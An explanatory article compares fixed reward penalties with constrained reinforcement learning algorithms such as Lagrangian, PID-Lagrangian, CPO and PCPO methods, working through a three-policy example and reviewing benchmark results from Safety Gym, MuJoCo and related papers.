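# Fixed reward penalties compared with constrained reinforcement learning algorithms: what the experiments show

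## What is a fixed penalty, and what do constrained algorithms do instead?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the task is going. Over many attempts, the training algorithm makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to more reward. Researchers have used it to train agents that play Atari games, play Go and control simulated robots.

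An agent trained only to maximise reward can cause harm. For example, a robot arm may learn to assemble parts quickly with movements that break nearby machinery or hurt people. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to train agents to do the task while limiting such harm, and designers have two standard approaches. They can use a fixed penalty, which subtracts a set amount from the reward each time an unsafe event occurs. Or they can set a limit on total unsafe behaviour and use a constrained algorithm, which adjusts the training until the agent meets that limit.

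Any ordinary training algorithm can use a fixed penalty, but nobody knows beforehand how large the penalty should be. A limit is easier to state, but it requires a more complicated, constrained algorithm. Which method works better is mostly an experimental question, and the experiments are hard to judge without knowing what each method does at every training step.

### Return, cost and the cost limit

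A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each available action a probability in each situation. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training means changing the network's parameters θ. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Its return is the sum of its rewards, and J_R(π) is the average return of policy π.

When something unsafe happens, such as a robot touching a hazard, the environment outputs a number called a cost, which is separate from the reward. J_C(π) is the average total cost of an episode under policy π. The cost limit, d, is the largest average episode cost the designer accepts, and a policy is feasible if its measured average cost is at or below d.

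Put together, these pieces make a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Mathematicians had studied CMDPs for decades, mostly in small problems with known dynamics. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) then introduced a method for training neural networks on them with guarantees at every update.

The constraint applies to an average. A policy that causes 20 units of cost in every episode has the same J_C as one that causes 200 units in one episode out of ten and none in the others, so both count as equally safe in a CMDP. Theoretical papers tend to discount rewards and costs, multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step before they occur. Experiments on tasks of fixed length can use the plain sum instead.

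### The fixed penalty

Under a fixed penalty the designer picks a number λ, the penalty weight, which converts cost into lost reward, and trains an ordinary algorithm to

maximise J_R(π) − λJ_C(π).

At each step, the environment returns a reward r and a cost c. The training algorithm receives r − λc in place of r and needs no other change. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) call this quantity the penalised reward in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*.

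The cost limit, d, does not appear in the formula. A designer who uses a fixed penalty picks λ and finds out after training what cost it led to. With a constrained algorithm, the designer picks d and the algorithm sets λ or its equivalent. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), an essay on deep learning in general, describes this as the difference between setting a trade-off with a coefficient and setting a level with a constraint.

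For example, suppose a robot has to carry parcels across a room full of hazards, and the designer sets the limit d to 25. This is a common choice. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, reports results for all of the library's safe algorithms at that limit. The robot has only three policies available. The fast one drives straight through the hazards, the moderate one goes round most of them, and the slow one hardly moves.

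| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 0.02 | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 60 | 8.8 | 4.0 | −20.0 |
| Moderate | 8 | 20 | 7.6 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Slow | 3 | 2 | 2.96 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

A cost of 60 is realistic for an agent that ignores hazards. On a task where a simple robot travels between goals, OmniSafe lists an average cost of about 56 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that ignores cost.

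Of the three policies, the moderate one has the highest return within the cost limit. With a fixed penalty, it scores highest only if the weight λ is between 0.05 and about 0.28. Going from the moderate policy to the fast one adds 2 units of return and 40 units of cost, or 0.05 units of return per unit of cost, so the fast policy scores higher if λ is below 0.05. Going from the slow policy to the moderate one adds 5 units of return and 18 units of cost, or about 0.28 per unit, so the slow policy scores higher than the moderate one if λ is above that figure. On a plot of return against cost, these two rates are the slopes of the return-cost frontier, the curve of the best achievable return at each level of cost. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimates this frontier for eight benchmark tasks.

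An agent trained with too small a penalty weight does the task well but breaks the limit by a wide margin, while one trained with too large a weight is safe but close to useless. From either result, the designer can tell whether to raise or lower the weight, but not by how much.

The window's upper edge is between five and six times its lower edge, so a designer who knew nothing about the scale of the rewards and tried successive powers of ten would land inside a window of that width about three times in four. But the window's position depends on that scale. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the right weights run from 0.5 to 2.8, even though the task, the three policies and the limit of 25 stay the same.

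### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method keeps the penalised objective and lets the weight move during training. It starts from an expression known as the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For any given λ the extra term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises the Lagrangian is also the one that maximises the fixed-penalty objective. The new element is the search over λ. The method looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and, at the same time, for the weight, zero or higher, that makes L as small as possible. If cost is above the limit, raising the weight lowers L. If cost is below the limit, lowering the weight does. Following that slope gives the gradient update:

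λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is the step size of the weight, a small positive number. One round of training then goes as follows.

1. The agent runs its current policy for a number of episodes, and the algorithm averages the cost to estimate J_C.
2. The algorithm subtracts d, multiplies the difference by η and adds the result to λ. If the new weight comes out negative, the algorithm sets it to zero.
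3. An ordinary training step improves the policy on the penalised reward r − λc, with the new weight in it.

Tessler and colleagues change the weight much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond to each weight before the weight changes again. Their proof that the procedure converges assumes that the ratio of the weight's step size to the policy's step size shrinks to zero as training goes on.

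If η is zero, the weight stays at its starting value and the procedure is a fixed penalty, as Ramirez and colleagues state for deep learning in general. A fixed penalty and a Lagrangian method can therefore share the same network, policy update and code, and differ only in η. They usually also differ in the starting weight. Lagrangian methods mostly start it at zero, whereas a fixed penalty applies its full weight from the first update, when it may keep an unskilled agent from learning the task at all.

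We can apply the update to the three-policy example with η = 0.002 and λ starting at 0. We assume that after every change of weight, the training step finds the policy that scores best, choosing the one with the lower cost if two tie.

| Update | Weight before | Best policy | Cost minus limit | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | +35 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.07 | Moderate | −5 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.06 | Moderate | −5 | 0.05 |
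| 4 | 0.05 | Moderate (tie with fast) | −5 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | Fast | +35 | 0.11 |
| 6 to 12 | 0.11 falling to 0.05 | Moderate | −5 each time | 0.04 |
| 13 | 0.04 | Fast | +35 | 0.11 |

A single update moves the weight into the window, without a search or prior knowledge of the exchange rates, but the weight does not stay there. The moderate policy has a cost of 20, which is under the limit, so each update lowers the weight by 0.01 until it drops below 0.05 and the fast policy returns. That policy exceeds the limit by 35, so the weight jumps to 0.11 and then starts falling again. From update 5 onwards, the pattern repeats every eight updates, one with the fast policy and seven with the moderate one.

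Over a full cycle the average cost is (60 + 7 × 20) / 8 = 25, exactly the limit, and the average return is 8.25, a little more than the moderate policy earns by itself. A CMDP allows randomized policies, and an agent that chose the fast policy one time in eight and the moderate policy otherwise would have the same average cost and return. No mixture of the three policies can earn more within the limit, so the oscillating weight produces the best mixture over time. But a designer normally stops training at some point and keeps the current policy, which could be either the moderate policy or the fast one, whose cost is more than twice the limit.

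Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, some weight makes the maximum of the Lagrangian equal to the best return of any feasible policy. The theorem does not show how to find that weight, and they add that tuning such weights by hand "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

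In the example, the weight in question is 0.05, the bottom edge of the window. At that weight, the fast policy, the moderate policy and every mixture of the two have the same penalised score. Even a designer who knew the ideal weight would therefore not know which policy it would produce, and one of the candidates has a cost of 60. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that such ties are to be expected. Its example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place. With most pairs of weights, the best policy neglects at least one of the regions. When both weights equal 1, every policy scores the same, so the score gives no basis for choosing between them.

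The same paper proves that a gradient update left running while the agent acts will meet the limit on average over the long run, with a return that falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. It also stresses that stopping at an arbitrary update does not guarantee a good policy. With η = 0.02, ten times the step size used above, the first update takes the weight from 0 to 0.70, which is above the window, so the slow policy has the highest penalized return. The weight then moves through values that select each of the three policies, and the average return over a cycle falls to about 6.4. A very small η keeps the weight close to 0.05, but the agent then spends more updates on the fast policy at the start of training, before the penalty grows large enough to move it off that policy. The step size also depends on the units of reward. If the rewards are multiplied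 by ten, η must be too, to produce the same run.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that where the trade-off curve between objective and constraint has a dent in it, no fixed weight selects the points inside the dent. They give a one-variable problem in which every fixed weight leads either to a violation or to far more caution than the limit requires. The objection is sound for deep learning in general, but it matters less in reinforcement learning, because mixing policies fills in the dents. Paternain and colleagues base their proof on this fact. If two policies reach two points on the curve, then for every point on the straight line between them, some policy reaches it. They also show that this very nearly holds when the policy is a sufficiently flexible neural network. The curve can still have straight stretches, and all the points on such a stretch tie at the same weight.

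These problems matter less to a designer who would accept a return of 8. The main difficulty is then finding the window, since any constant weight well inside it selects the moderate policy at every update. The designer gives up a quarter of a unit of return in exchange for a stable result.

### PID control of the weight

Oscillation is a problem in practice as well as in theory. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that cost overshot or oscillated under the gradient update in most of the environments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They explain this with an idea from control engineering. The gradient update sets the weight by adding up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The weight keeps rising as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost reaches the limit, when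 the pressure should ease. The policy keeps getting more cautious, and cost falls well below the limit. The weight then falls, and cost rises again.

Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose name stands for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. At each update the algorithm computes three quantities:

- the present excess, Δ = J_C − d;
- the accumulated excess, I ← max(0, I + Δ);
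- the latest rise in cost, ∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C).

It then sets the weight afresh:

λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears when the violation does, which damps the swings. The derivative term acts while cost is rising, so it can act before cost reaches the limit. It is zero when cost falls, so it never pushes the agent toward more risk. The integral term is still necessary because without it the weight would drop to zero as soon as cost settled at the limit. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is the plain gradient update with K_I in place of η.

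Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on a four-legged simulated robot called Doggo, at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With only the integral term, at K_I = 0.01, cost oscillated throughout training. Adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations.

No choice of gains would stop the cycle in the three-policy example. The weight can hold steady at a positive value only if the accumulated excess stops changing, which requires a policy with a cost of exactly 25, and none of the three has that cost. Neural networks change in small steps and can settle on intermediate behaviours, so damping can help. In the one-variable problem of Ramirez and colleagues, the plain gradient update failed to converge, while a version with enough proportional control found the constrained solution at every limit they tried.

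### CPO and PCPO

Projection-based methods restrict or correct each policy update so that the policy's predicted cost stays within the limit. They don't carry a weight from one update to the next.

Both of the main algorithms in this family build on the trust region, a cap on how far the policy may move in one update. The cap is needed because the algorithm has data only from the current policy. It uses those data to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much more reward, or how much more cost, the action leads to than the policy's average in the same situation. Advantages predict the effect of a policy change well only when the change is small. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) takes the best reward step within such a region without accounting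 for cost.

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, is the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues. It adds the cost limit to that step. Let x be the proposed change in the network's parameters, g the direction in which reward rises fastest, b the direction in which cost rises fastest, and e = J_C − d the present excess over the limit. The algorithm then solves

maximise g·x subject to e + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ.

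The first condition is the linearised cost constraint, which treats cost as changing linearly with the parameters. The second is the trust region, where H is the matrix used to approximate KL divergence for small steps and δ is the size of the region. An update has four stages.

1. The agent collects episodes with the current policy, and the algorithm estimates g, b, H and e from them.
2. If some step satisfies both conditions, the algorithm computes the best one. The solution is proportional to H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν is in effect a penalty weight on cost.
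3. If no step inside the trust region can satisfy the cost condition, the algorithm forgets about reward for this update and takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.
4. A line search shortens the step until the sampled estimates of cost and KL divergence respect their bounds.

The weight ν in the second stage is the closest link to the other methods. CPO also puts a weight on cost, but it calculates that weight from scratch at every update, using the current excess and gradients, whereas a Lagrangian method keeps its weight from the previous update and adjusts it slightly.

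Achiam and colleagues prove that if the current policy is feasible, an exact solution of the trust-region problem leads to a new policy whose cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any situation. The bound tightens as the trust region shrinks. It is loose at ordinary settings, since a discount factor of 0.99 makes 1/(1 − γ)² equal to 10,000. The linear approximation and the sampling bring in further errors that the bound does not cover, and the recovery step and line search are there to deal with them.

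Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update into two steps. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes a plain TRPO step towards higher reward, ignoring the cost limit. If the resulting policy violates the same linearised cost constraint, PCPO then moves it to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint, by stepping against the cost gradient just far enough to bring predicted cost down to d. "Nearest" can mean nearest in ordinary parameter distance or in KL divergence between policies, and the two versions can converge to different final policies.

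Enforcing the limit after the reward step can reduce the reward gained, as a case with two parameters shows. Suppose the policy sits exactly at the limit, reward rises equally fast in both parameters, only the first parameter affects cost, and the trust region is a circle of radius 1. CPO accounts for the constraint when it computes the step, so it moves only the second parameter, by 1. PCPO first moves both parameters by about 0.71 and then cancels the move in the first, which leaves a step of 0.71 in the second. Both stay within the limit, but PCPO gains less reward. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer constrained algorithm, similarly describes PCPO's update as simpler than CPO's but notes that it enforces the limit only after the reward step.

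PCPO has an advantage when the current policy is already over the limit. CPO may then have to switch to its recovery step, whereas PCPO applies its usual projection, even if that means stepping outside the trust region. This weakens Yang and colleagues' guarantees, because the worst-case violation after the update grows as the current policy gets further over the limit.

### FOCOPS and P3O

Two further algorithms appear often in the benchmarks, and both avoid the computationally heavy matrix calculations of CPO and PCPO. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduces FOCOPS, which first finds the best policy update that satisfies the constraint, even if the neural network cannot represent the resulting policy. It then uses ordinary gradient steps to bring the network close to that policy. The more an action's reward advantage exceeds ν times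 its cost advantage, the more likely the ideal update makes that action. FOCOPS adjusts ν with the same gradient rule as a Lagrangian method.

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO's training loss only when the predicted cost exceeds the limit. The penalty is κ times the predicted excess. Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that, before approximations, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the ideal Lagrangian weight. They also find that one constant κ works well across tasks in practice.

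P3O is therefore a penalty with a constant coefficient, but unlike a fixed penalty it penalises only cost above the limit. In the three-policy example, the fast policy exceeds the limit by 35 and would score 10 − 35κ, while the moderate and slow policies would keep their full returns of 8 and 3. The moderate policy scores highest for any κ above about 0.057. If policies can be mixed, the ideal mixture, with a cost of exactly 25, scores highest for any κ above 0.05. Neither range has an upper limit, because policies within the cost limit incur no penalty and a larger κ therefore does not favour more cautious ones. An oversized κ still does harm, because the algorithm has to predict the cost of a new policy from data on the old one, and the worst-case error from that approximation grows in proportion to κ.

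## How were fixed penalties tested in the papers that introduced constrained methods?

The first experimental evidence against fixed penalties came from short comparisons in papers that introduced constrained algorithms. Achiam and colleagues included one in the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, and they describe its outcome for a task called Ant-Circle.

The ant is a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for running round a circle of radius 10. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip 6 units wide through the middle of the circle, and about four-fifths of the circle lies outside that strip. The cost limit is 10, and an episode has 500 steps. Achiam and colleagues smoothed the cost signal by adding a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would leave the strip within the next 20 steps.

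Achiam and colleagues trained TRPO, which has no cost limit of its own, with penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the ant maximised reward but incurred very large costs. With a weight of 5, it minimised cost but never learned to earn reward. CPO, given only the limit, kept the cost close to 10 while still performing the task. Achiam and colleagues concluded that fixed penalties can be highly sensitive to the weight, though they reported no results for weights between 1 and 5.

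### Sensitivity and inferiority

A fixed penalty is sensitive if a modest change in its weight changes the trained policy a great deal. It is inferior if even its best weight does worse than a constrained algorithm. Let F(λ) be the score of a policy trained with weight λ, and G the score of the constrained algorithm. Inferiority means that

max F(λ) < G,

where the maximum runs over all weights. An experiment with three weights gives only a lower bound on that maximum. The more sharply F changes with the weight, the more easily a coarse set of weights can miss its peak, so strong evidence of sensitivity weakens a coarse test of inferiority. Ant-Circle shows sensitivity. It leaves open how well a weight of 2 or 3 would have done.

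The policy learned at weight 5 cannot be the best one for that weight. In Achiam and colleagues' drawing, the best path within the limit runs in straight lines along the edges of the strip. An ant that ran slightly inside those edges would earn reward with little penalty, and would score higher than an ant that earns nothing, even at a weight of 50. Training failed to find such a policy. A better weight might have avoided this failure, but so might a penalty that started small and grew.

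Achiam and colleagues tried a similar number of settings for each method. For CPO, they tried three values of a setting that controls how it estimates the long-run effect of an action on cost. They kept 0.5 and found that 0.92 worked nearly as well, while 1 led to unsafe steps. For the Lagrangian method, they tried two step sizes and kept the better one. They tried three weights for the fixed penalty, but these spanned a factor of 50, and they did not test more weights in the range where the behaviour changed.

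### Six robots and a torque limit

Tessler and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2018 with RCPO, their Lagrangian method. They used six robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. To spare the robots' motors, each agent had to keep the average torque (turning force) it applied below 25%. All the agents trained with PPO on a million steps of experience. The fixed penalty weights were 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. Each cell below gives the final return, with average torque in brackets.

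| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Learned weight (RCPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 (30.4%) | 65.1 (37.4%) | 16.5 (32.8%) | 11.7 (2.4%) | 72.7 (24%) |
| Walker2d | 3364.1 (24.6%) | 3198.9 (28.4%) | 823.5 (13.6%) | 266.1 (17.8%) | 591.6 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2610.7 (31.5%) | 1768.2 (31.4%) | 865.9 (15.7%) | 329.4 (14.3%) | 1138.5 (26%) |
| Humanoid | 617.1 (28.6%) | 617.1 (28.1%) | 1151.8 (28.5%) | 119.4 (30.5%) | 606.1 (24.3%) |
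| HalfCheetah | 2989.5 (37.8%) | 2462.3 (40.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | −2.4 (13.9%) | 1547.1 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1313.1 (36.7%) | 1233.5 (35.9%) | 1012.2 (16.6%) | 957.2 (16.7%) | 1031.5 (15.2%) |

Tessler and colleagues conclude that RCPO found a feasible or nearly feasible policy on every robot, and that it did better than the fixed weights that met the limit on all but Walker2d, though they call the winner on Hopper unclear. The results are more even if the limit is applied strictly, because RCPO slightly exceeded it on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. RCPO met the limit on three robots. It won clearly on Swimmer, led by 2% on Ant, and was the only method to meet the limit on Humanoid. On Walker2d, the agent with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's return.

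No fixed weight was tried between 0.00001 and 0.1, which differ by a factor of ten thousand. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, the torque drops across that gap from well above the limit to well below it. A constant weight that brings these robots close to 25%, if one exists, probably lies in the gap. RCPO's learned weight was probably in the gap too. It started at zero and had a step size of 0.0000005. If torque is measured as a fraction, as the limit is in the paper's definitions, then an excess of 0.15 at every one of the million steps would have raised the weight to only 0.075.

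Chance accounts for some of the differences in the table. On the same assumption about units, a weight of 0.00001 lowers the return by at most 0.01 over 1,000 steps, so that column is effectively a second run without a penalty. On Hopper, its return differs from that of the column with no penalty by more than 800, which is larger than RCPO's lead of about 270 over the weight of 0.1 on the same robot.

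### The early-training argument

One of the two reasons Tessler and colleagues give for the poor results of constant weights is that returns differ in scale between robots, so a weight that suits one may not suit another. At a weight of 0.1, Ant kept about three-quarters of its unpenalised return and met the limit, while Swimmer lost most of its return and stayed above the limit.

The other reason is that a fixed penalty applies in full from the start of training, when the agent earns little reward. The quickest way to improve the penalised reward is then to cut the cost, for instance by hardly moving. Once the agent has learned to do this, small changes in its behaviour add cost before they bring any reward, so training stays in a poor local optimum. A Lagrangian method that starts its penalty weight at zero lets the agent learn the task first.

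They call this plausible and did not test it separately, but their results fit it well. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty can subtract at most 100 from HalfCheetah's return over 1,000 steps, or 600 if it adds up all six motors, yet the return fell by almost 3,000. RCPO's policy for the same robot had a return of 1547.1 and would have scored far higher under that penalty than the policy trained with it. On Humanoid, the policy trained at 0.1 had a higher return and a lower torque than the one trained at 100, so it would score better under any penalty weight, including 100.

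The Ant-Circle results fit the argument too. In the Lagrangian runs of Achiam and colleagues, the ant stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at about iteration 350, and then the cost rose sharply. Because the penalty weight started at zero and costs were low until then, the penalty put little pressure on the ant while it was learning. The drawback was that the weight was still too low when the ant began to run. On the simpler point-mass tasks, Achiam and colleagues tried starting the weight at 1,000, which kept the cost within the limit but could reduce the return substantially.

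If the early-training argument is right, a designer could raise the penalty weight gradually to a constant final value, or add the penalty after the agent has learned the task. Neither paper reports a run of either kind. Their comparisons test a constant weight applied from the first update, the simplest version of a fixed penalty and the one most exposed to the early-training problem.

Tessler and colleagues used one setting of RCPO for all six robots, while none of their fixed weights worked on all six. This favours RCPO on tuning, although its setting still involved choices, including a gradual decay of the step size to prevent oscillation. On a separate grid-world task, they started RCPO's weight at 0.6 to shorten the first phase of training.

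### A fixed weight beats a Lagrangian method

Two years later, Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) ran a comparison with more data in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*. They trained D4PG, an ordinary algorithm for continuous control, with fixed penalty weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and with a plain Lagrangian method whose weight started at zero. Their new algorithm, MetaL, is a Lagrangian method that also adjusts the step size of the weight's updates during training, to minimise the error in the agent's predictions of future penalised reward.

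The four tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart and to make three simulated robots walk. Each task had three cost limits and four levels of difficulty, and the results average eight seeds. Some combinations were impossible on purpose, because Calian and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a designer sets a limit that no policy can meet. They scored each method by its penalised return,

R − 1000 × max(0, J_C − d),

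where R is the ordinary return, which cannot exceed 1,000. Cost below the limit makes no difference to the score.

| Task | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | Plain Lagrangian | MetaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 649 | 163 | 162 | 162 | 504 | 657 |
| Humanoid | 258 | 196 | −568 | −621 | −170 | 383 |
| Quadruped | 818 | 837 | 632 | 524 | 773 | 828 |
| Walker | 840 | 851 | 608 | 409 | 807 | 843 |
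| Average | 641 | 512 | 209 | 119 | 479 | 678 |

The table again shows that the score is sensitive to the penalty weight. On cartpole, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 cuts the score by three-quarters. But a fixed weight of 0.1 scores higher than the plain Lagrangian method on every task, even though the comparison included only four fixed weights, spaced a factor of ten apart.

MetaL has the highest average, at 678. Choosing the best fixed weight for each task would give an average of 649, and nearly all of the difference comes from the humanoid. On the quadruped and the walker, the best fixed weight scores slightly higher than MetaL, but by less than the spread between runs. Calian and colleagues report that MetaL is significantly better than a weight of 0.1 on three tasks and a weight of 1 on two.

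The plain Lagrangian method scored low partly because some limits were impossible to meet. If no policy can bring the cost down to the limit, the penalty weight keeps rising and the return collapses. A fixed weight cannot rise in this way. At the easiest difficulty level with the loosest limits, where the constraint could be met, the plain Lagrangian method performed about as well as MetaL, while the fixed weight of 0.1 failed completely on the humanoid. That result is more relevant than the averages to a designer who knows that the limit is achievable.

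Training also failed on the humanoid under heavy penalties. With a penalty weight of 1, the return was 662 out of 1,000. With weights of 10 and 100, the return fell to about 1, and the cost exceeded the limit by more than it did with a weight of 1.

Both the fixed penalty and the constrained methods were tuned. The fixed penalty was tested with four weights, and picking the best one afterwards requires training with all of them. Calian and colleagues tried three versions of the objective that guides MetaL's step size and kept the best. They also trained both Lagrangian methods with several initial step sizes. The choice affected both methods, but MetaL did better at every value tested. With its worst initial step size, MetaL did about as well as the plain Lagrangian method did with its best.

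### Penalty baselines in 2026

Recent papers on constrained algorithms still describe the fixed penalty as an alternative, usually in a few lines. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as PPOCost.

*CSPO* goes further, arguing that penalty methods often need large or problem-dependent coefficients, which can make training noisy and the agent too cautious. This argument is about penalties on cost above the limit. Suppose the penalty is ρ times the square of the excess, and each extra unit of cost near the limit adds s units of return. The best policy then exceeds the limit by s/(2ρ), because a squared penalty is almost flat close to zero. In the earlier parcel-robot example, s is 0.05, so a coefficient of 0.01 leaves an excess of 2.5 units, and no finite coefficient removes the excess completely. This reasoning does not apply to a fixed penalty, because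 a finite weight can push the agent well under the limit.

Weak tests of the fixed penalty also persist. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, June 2026) introduced PS2-RL, which uses a known model of the robot's motion to correct any action that could lead to an unsafe state. Its penalty baselines used SAC (soft actor-critic), a widely used unconstrained algorithm, with penalty weights of only 1 and 1,000. For another baseline, which filters unsafe actions, the paper tested six values of one setting and two of another.

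The two tasks were keeping a vehicle in its lane and flying a quadrotor through a vertical loop under a ceiling. In both, the path the agent had to follow was designed to leave the safe region. The results below come from ten seeds with 1,000 test episodes each. Position error is the typical distance from the path.

| Method | Lane: position error | Lane: safe episodes | Loop: position error | Loop: safe episodes |
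|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, λ = 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| PS2-RL | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

Policies trained with a penalty weight of 1,000 were far safer than those from either constrained algorithm on both tasks, and on the loop they also followed the path more closely. Yun and colleagues did little separate tuning of the constrained algorithms, reusing the PS2-RL settings wherever those applied. For the quadrotor, they also started the penalty baselines from a policy that could already fly the loop, to avoid poor early exploration. This is one of the remedies that follow from the early-training argument.

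The cost limit in these tasks was zero, which favours a large fixed weight. A policy that never leaves the safe region incurs no penalty at any weight, so in theory no weight is too large. But with a weight of 1,000, the agent in the lane task stayed twice as far from its path as the PS2-RL agent did. This is probably because SAC explores with random actions, and near the edge of the lane a random action can trigger a penalty of 1,000, which teaches the agent to stay away from the edge. A weight of 30 or 100 might have kept most of the safety and made the agent less cautious, but Yun and colleagues did not train an agent with either weight.

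## Do projection-based methods beat Lagrangian methods on shared benchmarks?

The researchers who first tested fixed penalties mostly compared them with constrained algorithms they had designed themselves. Several benchmarks help show how strong those algorithms were by running many constrained algorithms on the same tasks. The main comparison is between Lagrangian methods and the projection-based methods CPO and PCPO.

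### Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran an early comparison of this kind in their 2019 paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym. Achiam was also the first author of the CPO paper.

In a Safety Gym task, a robot moves to a series of goals, presses a series of buttons or pushes a box to a series of goals. The robot is Point (which can turn and drive), Car (which has two driven wheels) or Doggo (which has four legs). Each combination of robot and task has one version with some obstacles and one with many, which makes 18 tasks. The obstacles include hazardous patches of floor, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. Their positions change at the start of every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a route. Every unsafe step adds 1 to the episode's cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, so up to 2.5% of an agent's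 steps could be unsafe.

Ray and colleagues trained CPO, Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, and standard PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost. They tuned the algorithms by hand and used three seeds per task. The scores below are relative to PPO. A violation of 1 means the agent exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did, and 0 means it met the limit.

| Algorithm | Return, all 18 tasks | Violation, all 18 tasks | Return, Point | Violation, Point | Return, Doggo | Violation, Doggo |
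|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.44 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The two Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the violations, while CPO removed about 40% of them. CPO also earned more than twice as much return, but Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. They note that the result contradicts the 2017 paper, in which CPO stayed within its limit and the Lagrangian method did not. On Doggo, the Lagrangian agents met the limit but earned almost no return, so meeting it is little evidence of whether they could do the task safely.

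Ray and colleagues did not train any agent with a fixed penalty. They argued against the method, citing earlier experiments, including those in the 2017 CPO paper. They objected that the weight is difficult to choose and that a fixed trade-off does not account for safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. A Lagrangian method whose weight starts at zero has a similar problem during training.

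### Later tests at the same limit

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the suite and released a library of algorithms called SafePO. They reported results for 20 navigation tasks similar to Safety Gym's, and for six velocity tasks, in which a robot earns reward for running but must stay under a speed limit. The cost limit was again 25.

PPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit on 19 of the 26 tasks, PCPO on 15, CPO on 14 and TRPO-Lagrangian on 12. CPO and PCPO met the limit on all six velocity tasks. On the navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian met it on 14 of 20, PCPO on nine, and CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on eight each.

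TRPO-Lagrangian is a closer match for CPO than PPO-Lagrangian is, because TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both build on TRPO's update. The large gap that Ray and colleagues found disappears when CPO is compared with TRPO-Lagrangian. The order is reversed on Doggo, where CPO had the lower cost on all four tasks and met the limit on three.

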